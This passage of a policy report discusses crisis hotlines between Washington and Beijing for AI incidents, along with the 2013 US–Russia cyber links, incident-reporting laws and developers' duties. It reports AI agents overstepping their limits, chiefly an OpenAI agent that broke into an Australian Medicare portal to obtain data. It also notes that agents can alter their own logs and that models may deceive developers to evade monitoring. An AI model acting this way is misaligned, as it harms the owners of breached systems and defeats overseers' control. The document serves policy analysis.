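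| Cybercrime hotline | Agreed in 2015, set up in 2016 | Law enforcement and domestic security officials | Cybercrime and related issues | Unclear |

American and Chinese diplomats began negotiating the leaders' line after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996 and announced it in April 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon proposed a military equivalent in the early 2000s but didn't get an agreement until February 2008. The paper lists the leaders' line and the cybercrime hotline among the existing mechanisms but doesn't report whether anyone has tested either recently. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, so they had little need to use their line, and outsiders could have missed a fault on it.

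More is known about the military link. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and agreed in November 2023 to restore it. The two sides have used it little since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarizes South China Morning Post reporting. Other military contacts resumed with two days of talks at the Pentagon in January 2024 (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*).

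In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said his department was "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel" and that communication was stronger than it had been in years. Robson (2026) reported the remarks in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American armed forces. Smith was speaking at the Chinese Embassy during an event for the anniversary of the PLA's founding, so he had some reason to describe relations favorably.

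Regional commanders have also talked, including in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, spoke by video with Wu Yanan, the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. Paparo said such discussions help clarify intent and urged the PLA to reconsider its dangerous tactics in the South China Sea, according to The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk*. An assessment quoted in The Watch, an American military magazine, found that this call and other talks had not given the two militaries a reliable crisis link.

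Lianhe Zaobao reported that Paparo met Yang Zhibin, who commands the Eastern Theater facing Taiwan, for the first time at a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September 2026. They discussed keeping channels open. Having met may make it easier for them to call each other, but neither is known to have a line for reaching the other at night.

The two governments are trying to make these contacts more permanent. They want military crisis contacts at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, citing the South China Morning Post. The most important part would be a direct channel between Paparo's command and Yang's.

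The military memorandum that Beijing announced in September could set this up, but Beijing didn't say whether the document would create a new hotline, establish procedures for existing ones or define triggers. UDN noted that the White House left the memorandum out of its own list of results. On 16 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant, again relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that progress was slow because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the document should cover.

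A joint Chinese and US military working group on crisis communication discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reports that the group first met in October 2020, when the two militaries agreed that they needed timely communication in a crisis. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the November session was only the group's fourth, and that officers held two rounds of talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement during 2026, in Hawaii and Shanghai. These meetings are good evidence that the two militaries talk when relations are calm, but they don't show that either would answer a call in a crisis.

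### How Washington and Moscow added cyber incidents in 2013

The United States and Russia faced a similar choice over cyberattacks and mostly used links they already had. Their presidents announced the arrangement on 17 June 2013. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Obama and Putin, 2013) describes threats to computer systems as political, military, criminal and terrorist, a range too wide for any single ministry to handle.

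The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out three links, each for different people:

- **Computer emergency teams.** The American team, in the Department of Homeland Security, would regularly exchange technical information with its Russian counterpart about malware that seemed to come from the other country.
- **The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.** Either government could make a formal inquiry about a cyber incident of national concern, which the centers' staff would pass to the right authorities.
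- **A voice line.** The White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could speak directly if a cyber incident became a crisis. The two governments would build this line into their existing secure hotline.

Suppose malware from a server in Russia turned up at an American power company. The American emergency team would send its Russian counterpart the server's address and a description of the code. If the malware then cut off a city's electricity, the State Department could ask Moscow through the Risk Reduction Center whether Russian authorities knew anything about it. The cybersecurity coordinator would call if the answer was alarming or none came.

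Unlike the US–China texts of September 2026, the announcement named an American office or post for every link, and a Russian one for every link except the emergency team link. The governments could do this because most of those offices were already in contact.

Obama and Putin also created a working group to assess new threats. The White House expected it to start work within a month, but it first met on 21 and 22 November, five months after the announcement, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. If the two governments had waited for the group to define a cyber incident before opening the links, the links would have started late. American and Chinese negotiators could likewise open a line for AI incidents before they finish defining such incidents.

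### The warning of October 2016

The best-known use of this arrangement came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. American officials later told reporters that the Obama administration had used the Risk Reduction Center's link to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the election.

It is hard to show that the warning changed anything. Emails stolen from Democrats continued to appear online until the vote. Obama later said that his government saw no further tampering with the election process after he told Putin in September to stop. But nobody outside Moscow knows what Russia would otherwise have done, and the October message was in addition to that conversation and other warnings.

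The link did at least carry a formal message to a known office even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were much worse than at the time the two presidents agreed to set it up. Putin did not change his policy, but it would be unfair to blame the link for that.

The case is less informative about how the link would work after an accident. Obama and Putin had wanted to prevent a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis, but by late October 2016 the United States had already publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft, and was sending a threat rather than asking for an explanation.

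Any link that governments use for inquiries can also carry threats. If a desk in Beijing had received an American threat of retaliation last month, its staff would be more suspicious of an American notice today about a runaway AI agent. That is a reason to keep technical notices separate from political warnings, even if the same building handles both.

### The argument for using the old links

Supporters of adding AI to existing military and cyber links can argue that these links are already in place and staffed, and that an AI crisis will look like a military or cyber event. On this view, the officers who handle such events will be involved anyway, so a separate line would only give them another channel to monitor.

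Washington has crisis links with Beijing, but no known Risk Reduction Center link, which is the most useful part of its arrangement with Moscow. It would have to build one or use the telephone links for presidents, defence officials and police. None of those three is an obvious fit for a case in which a private company's AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computer systems without anyone's order. Even the police hotline is an awkward choice if there is no criminal to look for.

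An existing link also helps only if people think to use it for a new subject. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. The Americans asked for it back by radio, and Freeman and McFarland think nobody used the Defense Telephone Link. An explicit agreement that a link covers AI incidents would make it easier for the officer on duty to decide to use it, though it would not guarantee a call.

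Staffing is a stronger argument for the Risk Reduction Centers than for the links with China. The known calls and attempted calls on the Defense Telephone Link involve defence ministers and top commanders, so a conversation depends on whether someone very senior wants to talk.

Even the military link's best-known success depended on information from outside it. Before General Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart in 2020, the Pentagon had to learn that the PLA was afraid. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to Track II participants, who passed on the Chinese concerns. In an AI incident, the company and its analysts would have to supply the equivalent information before a general could say anything useful.

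The claim that an AI crisis will look like a military or cyber event is the most convincing of the three because of the danger of misattribution, which CISS has also raised. For example, a PLA officer watching a stray drone will want to hear from the American military, regardless of which software caused the problem.

But the event looks different where it starts. When an agent escapes from an American company, the first person to notice may be an engineer who sees a software fault and has never spoken to the Pentagon. An incident at the third-country laboratory in Ruhl's example might not look like a military or cyber event to anyone until the system had done some damage. The premise is a good reason to tell the military about AI incidents quickly, but not necessarily to send it every notice first.

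### The argument for a separate line

One argument for a separate line is that civilian companies own most of the advanced AI models. According to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, Bessent was referring in November to incidents connected with each country's own models. A Chinese company would probably be more willing to tell a civilian regulator about a fault if the regulator didn't have to send the report through the PLA.

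This reasoning doesn't cover military AI, and a separate line could be military. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated hotline between the US and Chinese militaries for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* includes his proposal and one by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

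Together, the two proposals would give the people on the line a simpler question to answer. If both militaries followed Sisson's rule, a Chinese officer who saw an American AI system attacking a nuclear command network could ask whether a person had ordered it. If nobody had, the system had either malfunctioned or come under someone else's control. The officer would still have to decide whether to believe the American answer.

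The need for AI expertise is only a weak argument for a separate line, because an AI specialist can be on call for an existing line just as easily. The Geneva talks, where technical people faced diplomats, showed why states need to hire the right people for either kind of line.

The strongest reason to keep AI off the military link is that Beijing suspended the link in August 2022, and about fifteen months passed before an agreement to restore it. If an AI agent had broken into a Chinese network during those months, relations would have been poor and the link closed.

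Making an AI line civilian might not protect it from suspension. In the same week of August 2022, Beijing also suspended climate talks and counter-narcotics cooperation with Washington, neither of which was military. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese side saw the earlier AI dialogue as somewhat similar to the climate talks because it was partly technical work and partly a pillar of the wider relationship. If officials in Beijing see the AI incident channel the same way, they could suspend it to make the same kind of point.

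The value of a second line therefore depends on why the first one fails. Suppose each line is unavailable one night in ten. If the causes are unrelated, such as a broken cable or a sick officer, both will be down only one night in a hundred. If both are down because Beijing closed them over Taiwan, they fail on the same nights and the second line adds nothing. Both kinds of failure probably occur, so a separate line is worth having but not something to rely on.

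A low profile may protect a line better than a civilian label. Freeman and McFarland advise Washington to favour contacts that won't become targets for suspension. They point to the talks that American and Chinese diplomats quietly kept up from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though the two countries didn't recognise each other and Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear attack. The talks were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland say the talks are credited with reducing the risk of conflict at several points. If Beijing closed a desk in protest, it would get little publicity if the desk only sent dull technical notices. The AI incident channel has already lost some of that protection, because two presidents announced it.

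### A technical contact that can pass cases up

A hybrid would send notices to a technical AI contact first and pass urgent cases to the links between militaries or leaders. The 2013 arrangement came close to this, with engineers at the bottom and presidential aides at the top. But the White House's description doesn't say when a case should move from one level to the next or who decides.

Godek and Elmgren would divide the work by subject. They would use three defence channels for physical military equipment: the Defense Telephone Link, the maritime talks and the defence policy talks. This division works well for a stray drone, which is a military matter from the start. A cyber intrusion by an AI agent is harder to place, because it can begin as a company's mistake and become a military matter an hour later, when someone notices what the agent has reached.

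For such cases, the two governments would need rules for handing over a case while it is still developing. A workable set might be:

1. **Look at the target and the reaction, not the suspected cause.** A case moves up if the agent has reached a military system or vital infrastructure, if either side's forces have responded, or if one government asks whether the other ordered the attack. Sisson's advice that incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders would fit here.
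2. **Let either desk hand over alone.** If both had to agree, an official who was embarrassed by the incident could hold it back.
3. **Use one case number on every link.** Otherwise the PLA and a civilian agency might receive two descriptions of the same intrusion and conclude that there had been two.
4. **Keep the technical desks talking.** Generals can discuss intentions while engineers continue to exchange addresses and ways to block the agent.
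5. **Set a time limit.** If nobody acknowledges the message within, say, fifteen minutes, the sender tries the next link and tells the technical desk.
6. **Explain the handover in a fixed sentence.** It should say that the case moved because of the rules and that nobody has yet concluded the act was hostile.

The last rule exists because a handover can itself cause alarm. A Chinese general who hears about a computer fault from the Pentagon will naturally suppose it is something more. He would have less reason to suspect this if the two governments had already handed over a few harmless cases in drills.

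The time limit would be easier to meet in writing. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's idea of a text hotline on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying. They explain that junior Chinese officials risk being accused of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. Their superiors might still be willing to authorise a simple acknowledgement in advance.

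Someone also has to maintain the rules when governments change. Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan coordinator for relations with China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on from one administration to the next. That official could keep the contact lists for all the American links and notice when a link no longer reached anyone. However, a later president could abolish the post.

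### One intrusion by three routes

Changing one detail of the Chengdu hospital case shows how much the route matters. The PLA runs hospitals. Suppose this is one of them, and the American company whose agent has broken in doesn't know that. Military contacts are open that night.

With a separate civilian line, Washington sends the agent's internet addresses to a civilian desk in Beijing within minutes. The analyst there looks up the hospital and finds that it belongs to the military. His information is accurate, but he must find someone in the PLA who will accept it, and the military's staff may not take his calls. Meanwhile, the PLA's own specialists can see only that somebody in America has attacked a military network.

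If the two governments have extended their existing links to cover AI, the American official has to choose one. The police hotline would reach people who investigate crimes, and the presidents' line seems excessive for an attack on a hospital. He asks the Pentagon to use the Defense Telephone Link. The call reaches the organisation that might retaliate, and an American officer can tell it that his forces didn't order the attack. But the officer is a poor source of technical detail. If he has to read out forty internet addresses through an interpreter, one wrong digit could leave the agent connected or cut off an unrelated server.

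Under the hybrid, one technical desk sends the addresses to the other as text. The Chinese analyst sees that the hospital is military and hands the case over under the first rule. The PLA receives the same addresses with the same case number and blocks them. Once the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have checked that no American agency ordered the intrusion, a senior American officer calls over the Defense Telephone Link to say so. The hybrid leaves less to improvisation than the other two routes, but it adds a point of failure because the analyst has to recognise that the hospital is military.

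| | Separate civilian line | AI added to old links | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First message goes to | A civilian AI desk | The PLA, by telephone | A technical desk, then the PLA |
| How the hospital learns what to block | Quickly, if the PLA accepts the desk's information | Slowly, by voice | Quickly, after the handover |
| Who denies that Washington ordered it | Nobody on this line | A senior American officer | A senior American officer, on the military link |
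| If Beijing has suspended military contacts | The facts still arrive, unless Beijing closes this line too | Only the presidents' line is left for a denial | The facts still arrive, but the denial needs another route |

The last row is the hardest for the hybrid. If the military link is closed, the American officer could ask the technical desk to carry his denial. The denial would probably arrive, and it might be the most valuable message the desk ever sent. But Beijing closed the military link to stop hearing from the Pentagon, and it might start to see the technical desk as another Pentagon channel. The presidents' line would be a safer route for the denial, if it works.

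## What AI developers would have to report and do

None of the three routes can start until the American company tells an official in Washington what its agent has done. In one well-documented case, a company whose agent had broken into a foreign government's website took almost three months to tell that government.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent found a way to make the server of a statistics portal carry out its instructions without an account or password, and it read some non-public files. The portal belonged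 to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so published accounts give both dates.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing old test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. On 10 September, at 2:42 am Canberra time, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported the breach to the national cyber security centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

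| Stage | Time it took | What might have shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of test runs |
| From the record to the email | 29 days | A duty to report, with a deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed point of contact in Canberra |

By itself, a crisis line between Washington and Canberra could have shortened only the last stage, about a tenth of the total time. Australia is a close American ally, so officials in Washington could have phoned Canberra on any of those 92 days if they had known there was something to report.

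Suppose the portal had belonged to China's national health insurance system. Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion in their own records in July and traced it to an American company. By September they would have had two months to conclude that it was espionage. OpenAI could explain by email how the agent got in, but it can't speak for American intelligence agencies, and Beijing would want to know whether one of those agencies now had the files. A line between the two governments would be much more useful in this case than in the Australian one, but Washington could use it only after OpenAI had told someone there about the intrusion.

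### Who has to speak first

A warning usually has to pass from the company to its home government, then to the foreign government, and then to whoever runs the affected system. Paul Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Australian figures fit his view, since 83 of the 92 days passed before any Australian official had a message to read.

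The other nine days are a reason not to leave the hotline until last, because the notice Services Australia received was accurate but took days to reach anyone senior. A government can fix its own list of contacts while its parliament is still arguing about a reporting law, as Elmgren and Koh recommend.

OpenAI wrote directly to the foreign agency instead of going through Washington. That is quicker when the two countries are friends, and Washington has no reason to object. It is riskier with China. A Chinese official who gets an email from an American company about a "security vulnerability" in a government system may well mistake it for another attack, and his superiors may ask why Washington has said nothing.

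Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell. Engineers can naturally respond in both ways without wanting to hide a breach. A reporting law therefore has to specify when honest companies must stop investigating and report a breach, as well as deter dishonest ones.

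### What the law requires now

No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin pointed out, so the American duties come from states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds, set out in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025):

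- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

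New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but has a much shorter deadline. The European Union regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets specific deadlines for complying. China has had a rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but it isn't specific to AI.

| | Who reports | What event | To whom | By when |
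| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident, defined in similar terms | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened |
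| European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | A serious incident, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or, under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the Code, from 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| China (2025 reporting measures) | Operators of networks, whether or not they use AI | A cybersecurity incident above a minimum grade | The provincial cyberspace regulator; for critical infrastructure, the police and the sector's regulator | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

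Both American laws also require a company that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a local police force. Telling the police might well save lives near the company's data centre, but the rule doesn't require anyone to pass the warning to an office with a direct line to Beijing.

The Medicare breach almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident under California's or New York's law, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the agent got past the portal's defences, not OpenAI's monitoring. The European category of cybersecurity breaches looks like a closer fit, though a lawyer could dispute whether this one was serious. If the two state deadlines had applied and had started on 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August, two weeks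 before OpenAI's email.

The same gap applied to the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description very well. However, the quoted passage is about monitoring, and a developer could monitor diligently without telling anyone what it found.

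California's Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to, according to the text on the legal research site CounselStack. Before sharing a report, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity and national security. New York's new office has similar discretion to share reports with other government bodies, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A warning meant for Beijing would therefore have to pass from a company to a state office and then to a federal one, and the state office could choose not to forward it.

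New York's law also suits a crisis line better because the 72 hours start when a company learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. Under California's wording, a company might claim that it hadn't discovered an incident until it finished investigating. Both states let companies amend a report later, so there is little reason to wait for a perfect first version.

The Chinese rule has the shortest deadlines but the same kind of gap, because it is written for operators whose own networks suffer an incident. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital, the company's own network might be working normally, and the company could argue that it had nothing to report. Chinese regulators have told developers to get better at detecting and blocking agents that escape control, but a developer could do both without telling the government.

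Australia may go further than any of them. According to Information Age, the Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. An Australian law could require OpenAI to notify the government directly, so Australia would no longer depend on the United States for the warning. China could pass a similar law, but it would have less power to enforce it because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

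### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI on 29 September 2026, a few days after the summit with Xi. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but did not sign. The one-page accord has no legal force.

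It asks each company for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks them again. The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the Accord doesn't prescribe a method.
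4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each board committee should have met to review compliance, according to CNA. The list of "critical areas" that the controls must monitor was still unfinished after the meeting, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which cites Semafor.

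Neither the four layers nor the December milestones include reporting to the government when something goes wrong. If a signatory's agent broke into a hospital in Chengdu, the internal team would tell the board committee, and the company would have kept its promise without telling anyone in Washington. The first layer could still make a crisis line much more useful, since the longest delay in the Australian case came before OpenAI had noticed anything. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they could use one of those meetings to agree on when a company should phone the government.

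### The company as a source of facts

A developer's most basic job is to tell its government what happened. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was quite a good example, apart from its timing and destination. It described the weakness the model had used, listed what the model had read and created on the server, said the company's review had found no sign of access to patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. Most of that would fit on the kind of standard form Elmgren and Koh recommend.

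An urgent notice would also need to include the details needed to block the agent. The company should say how much it trusts its own logs, since agents can alter them.

Finding these facts can be slow and expensive. By October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of over $500,000 a day. If a company reports nothing until such a search ends, its report will come too late to help a duty officer.

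OpenAI says it has accepted this, but its executives describe the new policy differently. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, promised Singapore nine days later that OpenAI would send an immediate alert once it was "confident" that it had identified an incident, but gave no deadline. A company can have partial information weeks before it is confident. Lehane added that some countries want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A short message on the first day and a fuller one later would satisfy both.

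### The engineer on call

Government analysts will have questions that the form doesn't cover. If the addresses sent to Chengdu don't match the hospital's records, for example, an engineer at the company probably knows why. Developers could keep someone available at all hours to answer the analysts, much as large online services keep engineers on call for outages.

This arrangement would work best if the engineer never spoke to Beijing. He would explain the agent's behaviour to the American analyst, who would decide what to pass on. An engineer trying to be helpful on an open line to a foreign government might describe how an unreleased model works. He might also say that no one in Washington was involved, which he could not know.

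The engineer also works for the company that caused the damage. In a bad case, he will probably have a lawyer with him, and the analyst should expect guarded answers about fault. Questions about what to block are easier, because the company also wants the agent stopped.

### A line between companies

Developers could also contact each other directly. This idea had been raised by 2023, when OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* by Shoker and colleagues, list crisis hotlines and incident sharing among six measures for the large general-purpose models that companies were then beginning to release. The participants thought that either AI laboratories or governments could carry out these measures, since most developers of such models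 are not governments.

American companies can already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A Chinese company, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), joined the main American developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which included a promise to "work toward information sharing". That promise falls far short of setting up a hotline, but it means a Chinese developer has publicly accepted the principle of sharing information.

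Direct contact can work quickly. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face established who was behind the attack by comparing their findings. A line between OpenAI and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, could help similarly if criminals were using a copy of Kimi against American hospitals. OpenAI could ask Moonshot for help with its product without sounding accusatory.

But a line between AI companies would not help the hospital in Chengdu, because Moonshot can't make the hospital block an address and has no particular reason to have its phone number. One company also can't reassure another about what a government intended. The line would be useful mainly when both companies have technical information about the same model or attack, and governments would want to hear about those calls soon afterwards.

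### Secrets, lawsuits and rivals

Companies have several reasons to keep quiet, and a reporting system has to deal with each of them.

**Trade secrets.** A detailed notice may show competitors what an unreleased model can do. CalMatters (2025) reports that California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and that companies may remove what they call trade secrets even from the versions legislators see. Removing too much could make a notice useless to a foreign hospital, but the hospital rarely needs the secrets. OpenAI's email referred only to "an OpenAI model" and described what the model had done to the server. A crisis notice could likewise describe the agent's behaviour and leave out its design.

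Legal liability can discourage companies from reporting intrusions, because a company that reports one admits that its software entered someone else's computer without permission. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so the company might have been legally safer saying nothing. Legislators could weaken the incentive to stay silent by promising that prosecutors won't use a prompt report against the company that sent it. The promise would have to cover only the report, or a reckless developer could escape responsibility by reporting early.

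A mandatory duty also helps, because executives don't have to explain to shareholders why they volunteered. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a duty and that the duty would provide "clear expectations". The company was apologising to angry legislators at the time and could hardly have opposed it, but the argument makes sense for any developer that expects more incidents.

**Antitrust.** Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and some companies may worry that an incident line would look like one. The risk seems small if they exchange only technical facts. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk would be greater if three laboratories used the line to agree not to release any models until spring. Such a pause might be sensible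 after a bad incident, but they would want a government's approval first.

Under Chinese rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation, unless that organisation makes the affected product. A Chinese laboratory could therefore warn OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software, but it couldn't tell an American hospital about an undisclosed flaw in a third company's program. If OpenAI told a Chinese software maker which flaw in its product an OpenAI agent had used, the company would have to tell the ministry within two days, so American engineers would have to assume that anything they told a Chinese company might reach its government.

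American law also complicates sending incident notices to some foreign developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send it many kinds of American technology. Few engineers would want to work out during an emergency whether explaining a runaway agent to Zhipu requires a licence. The department could give general permission for incident notices in advance.

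Because of these rules, a direct line between American and Chinese laboratories would probably work only with both governments' permission, and perhaps with both listening. It would then have few advantages over the governments' own line, except that the engineers could understand each other.

### A duty that would have caught the breach

The simplest improvement would be to base the reporting duty on unauthorised access, as Triolo's suggested trigger does, instead of on injury or catastrophe. A law might require a frontier developer to tell its government within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that one of its systems has entered a network in another country without permission. The government would then choose between an urgent call and a routine notice.

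Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to tell Washington about the Medicare breach by about 13 August, four weeks before it told Canberra. The number of notices looks manageable for now. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and its review of past tests went back to November 2025. Even if all of them were outside the United States, that would be roughly nine notices a month. By comparison, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center handled about fourteen messages a day in 2022. Other companies would add to the total, and it will grow as agents become more common.

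The law would have made no difference during the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the problem and so couldn't have reported it. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. When another of its agents hacked into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company told the state within 48 hours.

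## Proposals for lines among more than two states

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing have promised would not have helped Australia when an American company's agents broke into Australian government systems, because the officials who needed to know were in Canberra and Sydney.

Other parts of an incident can lie outside the two countries. If a company loses control of an agent on rented servers in Malaysia, someone there may have to switch the servers off. A third country may also see the danger first, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reportedly did with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

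Some crises may not involve the United States or China. In March 2022 an Indian missile came down in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, recount that India called the launch an accident and that nobody was hurt, but that people feared Pakistan might respond in kind. Nobody has blamed AI for that launch, but a faulty AI system could cause a similar scare between the two nuclear powers, and they could not use a hotline between Washington and Beijing to explain what had happened.

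### A directory of contacts

An official with urgent news for another government first has to find out whom to call. For cyber incidents, the United Nations keeps the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, to which each participating government nominates diplomatic and technical contacts. Governments can use it to contact their counterparts directly.

Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the idea for the directory to a 2013 report by government experts. States did not agree to create it until 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. Membership had risen to 116 by February 2025 (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025) and to more than 120 by October 2025 (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025), when roughly a third of the UN's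 members had still not joined.

In June 2024 the UN's disarmament office tested the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to reply within 24 hours. The American and Russian nuclear centers, by comparison, test their link every two hours. A contact who reliably answered within a day would have helped Australia, where OpenAI's email sat unread for about 36 hours, but would do little for a hospital under attack. UN bodies ran a first simulation exercise in March 2025, and states have since agreed to hold tests and exercises regularly.

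Governments could already use the directory to report a break-in by an AI agent, since that is a cyber incident whether or not a human ordered it. The directory wouldn't cover a stray drone or a dangerous model that hadn't yet attacked anything.

Member states have resisted expanding the directory. During the negotiations, some were concerned about adding a platform for sharing information in real time, and some didn't want governments to use the directory to judge each other's conduct. China and the United States were both wary of adding contacts at private companies, although with AI those companies hold most of the facts. A proposal for a common glossary failed after opponents argued that it would take too long and wouldn't succeed. States still haven't agreed on a standard form for messages. Two governments could probably agree on a form like Elmgren and Koh's much faster than 120 could.

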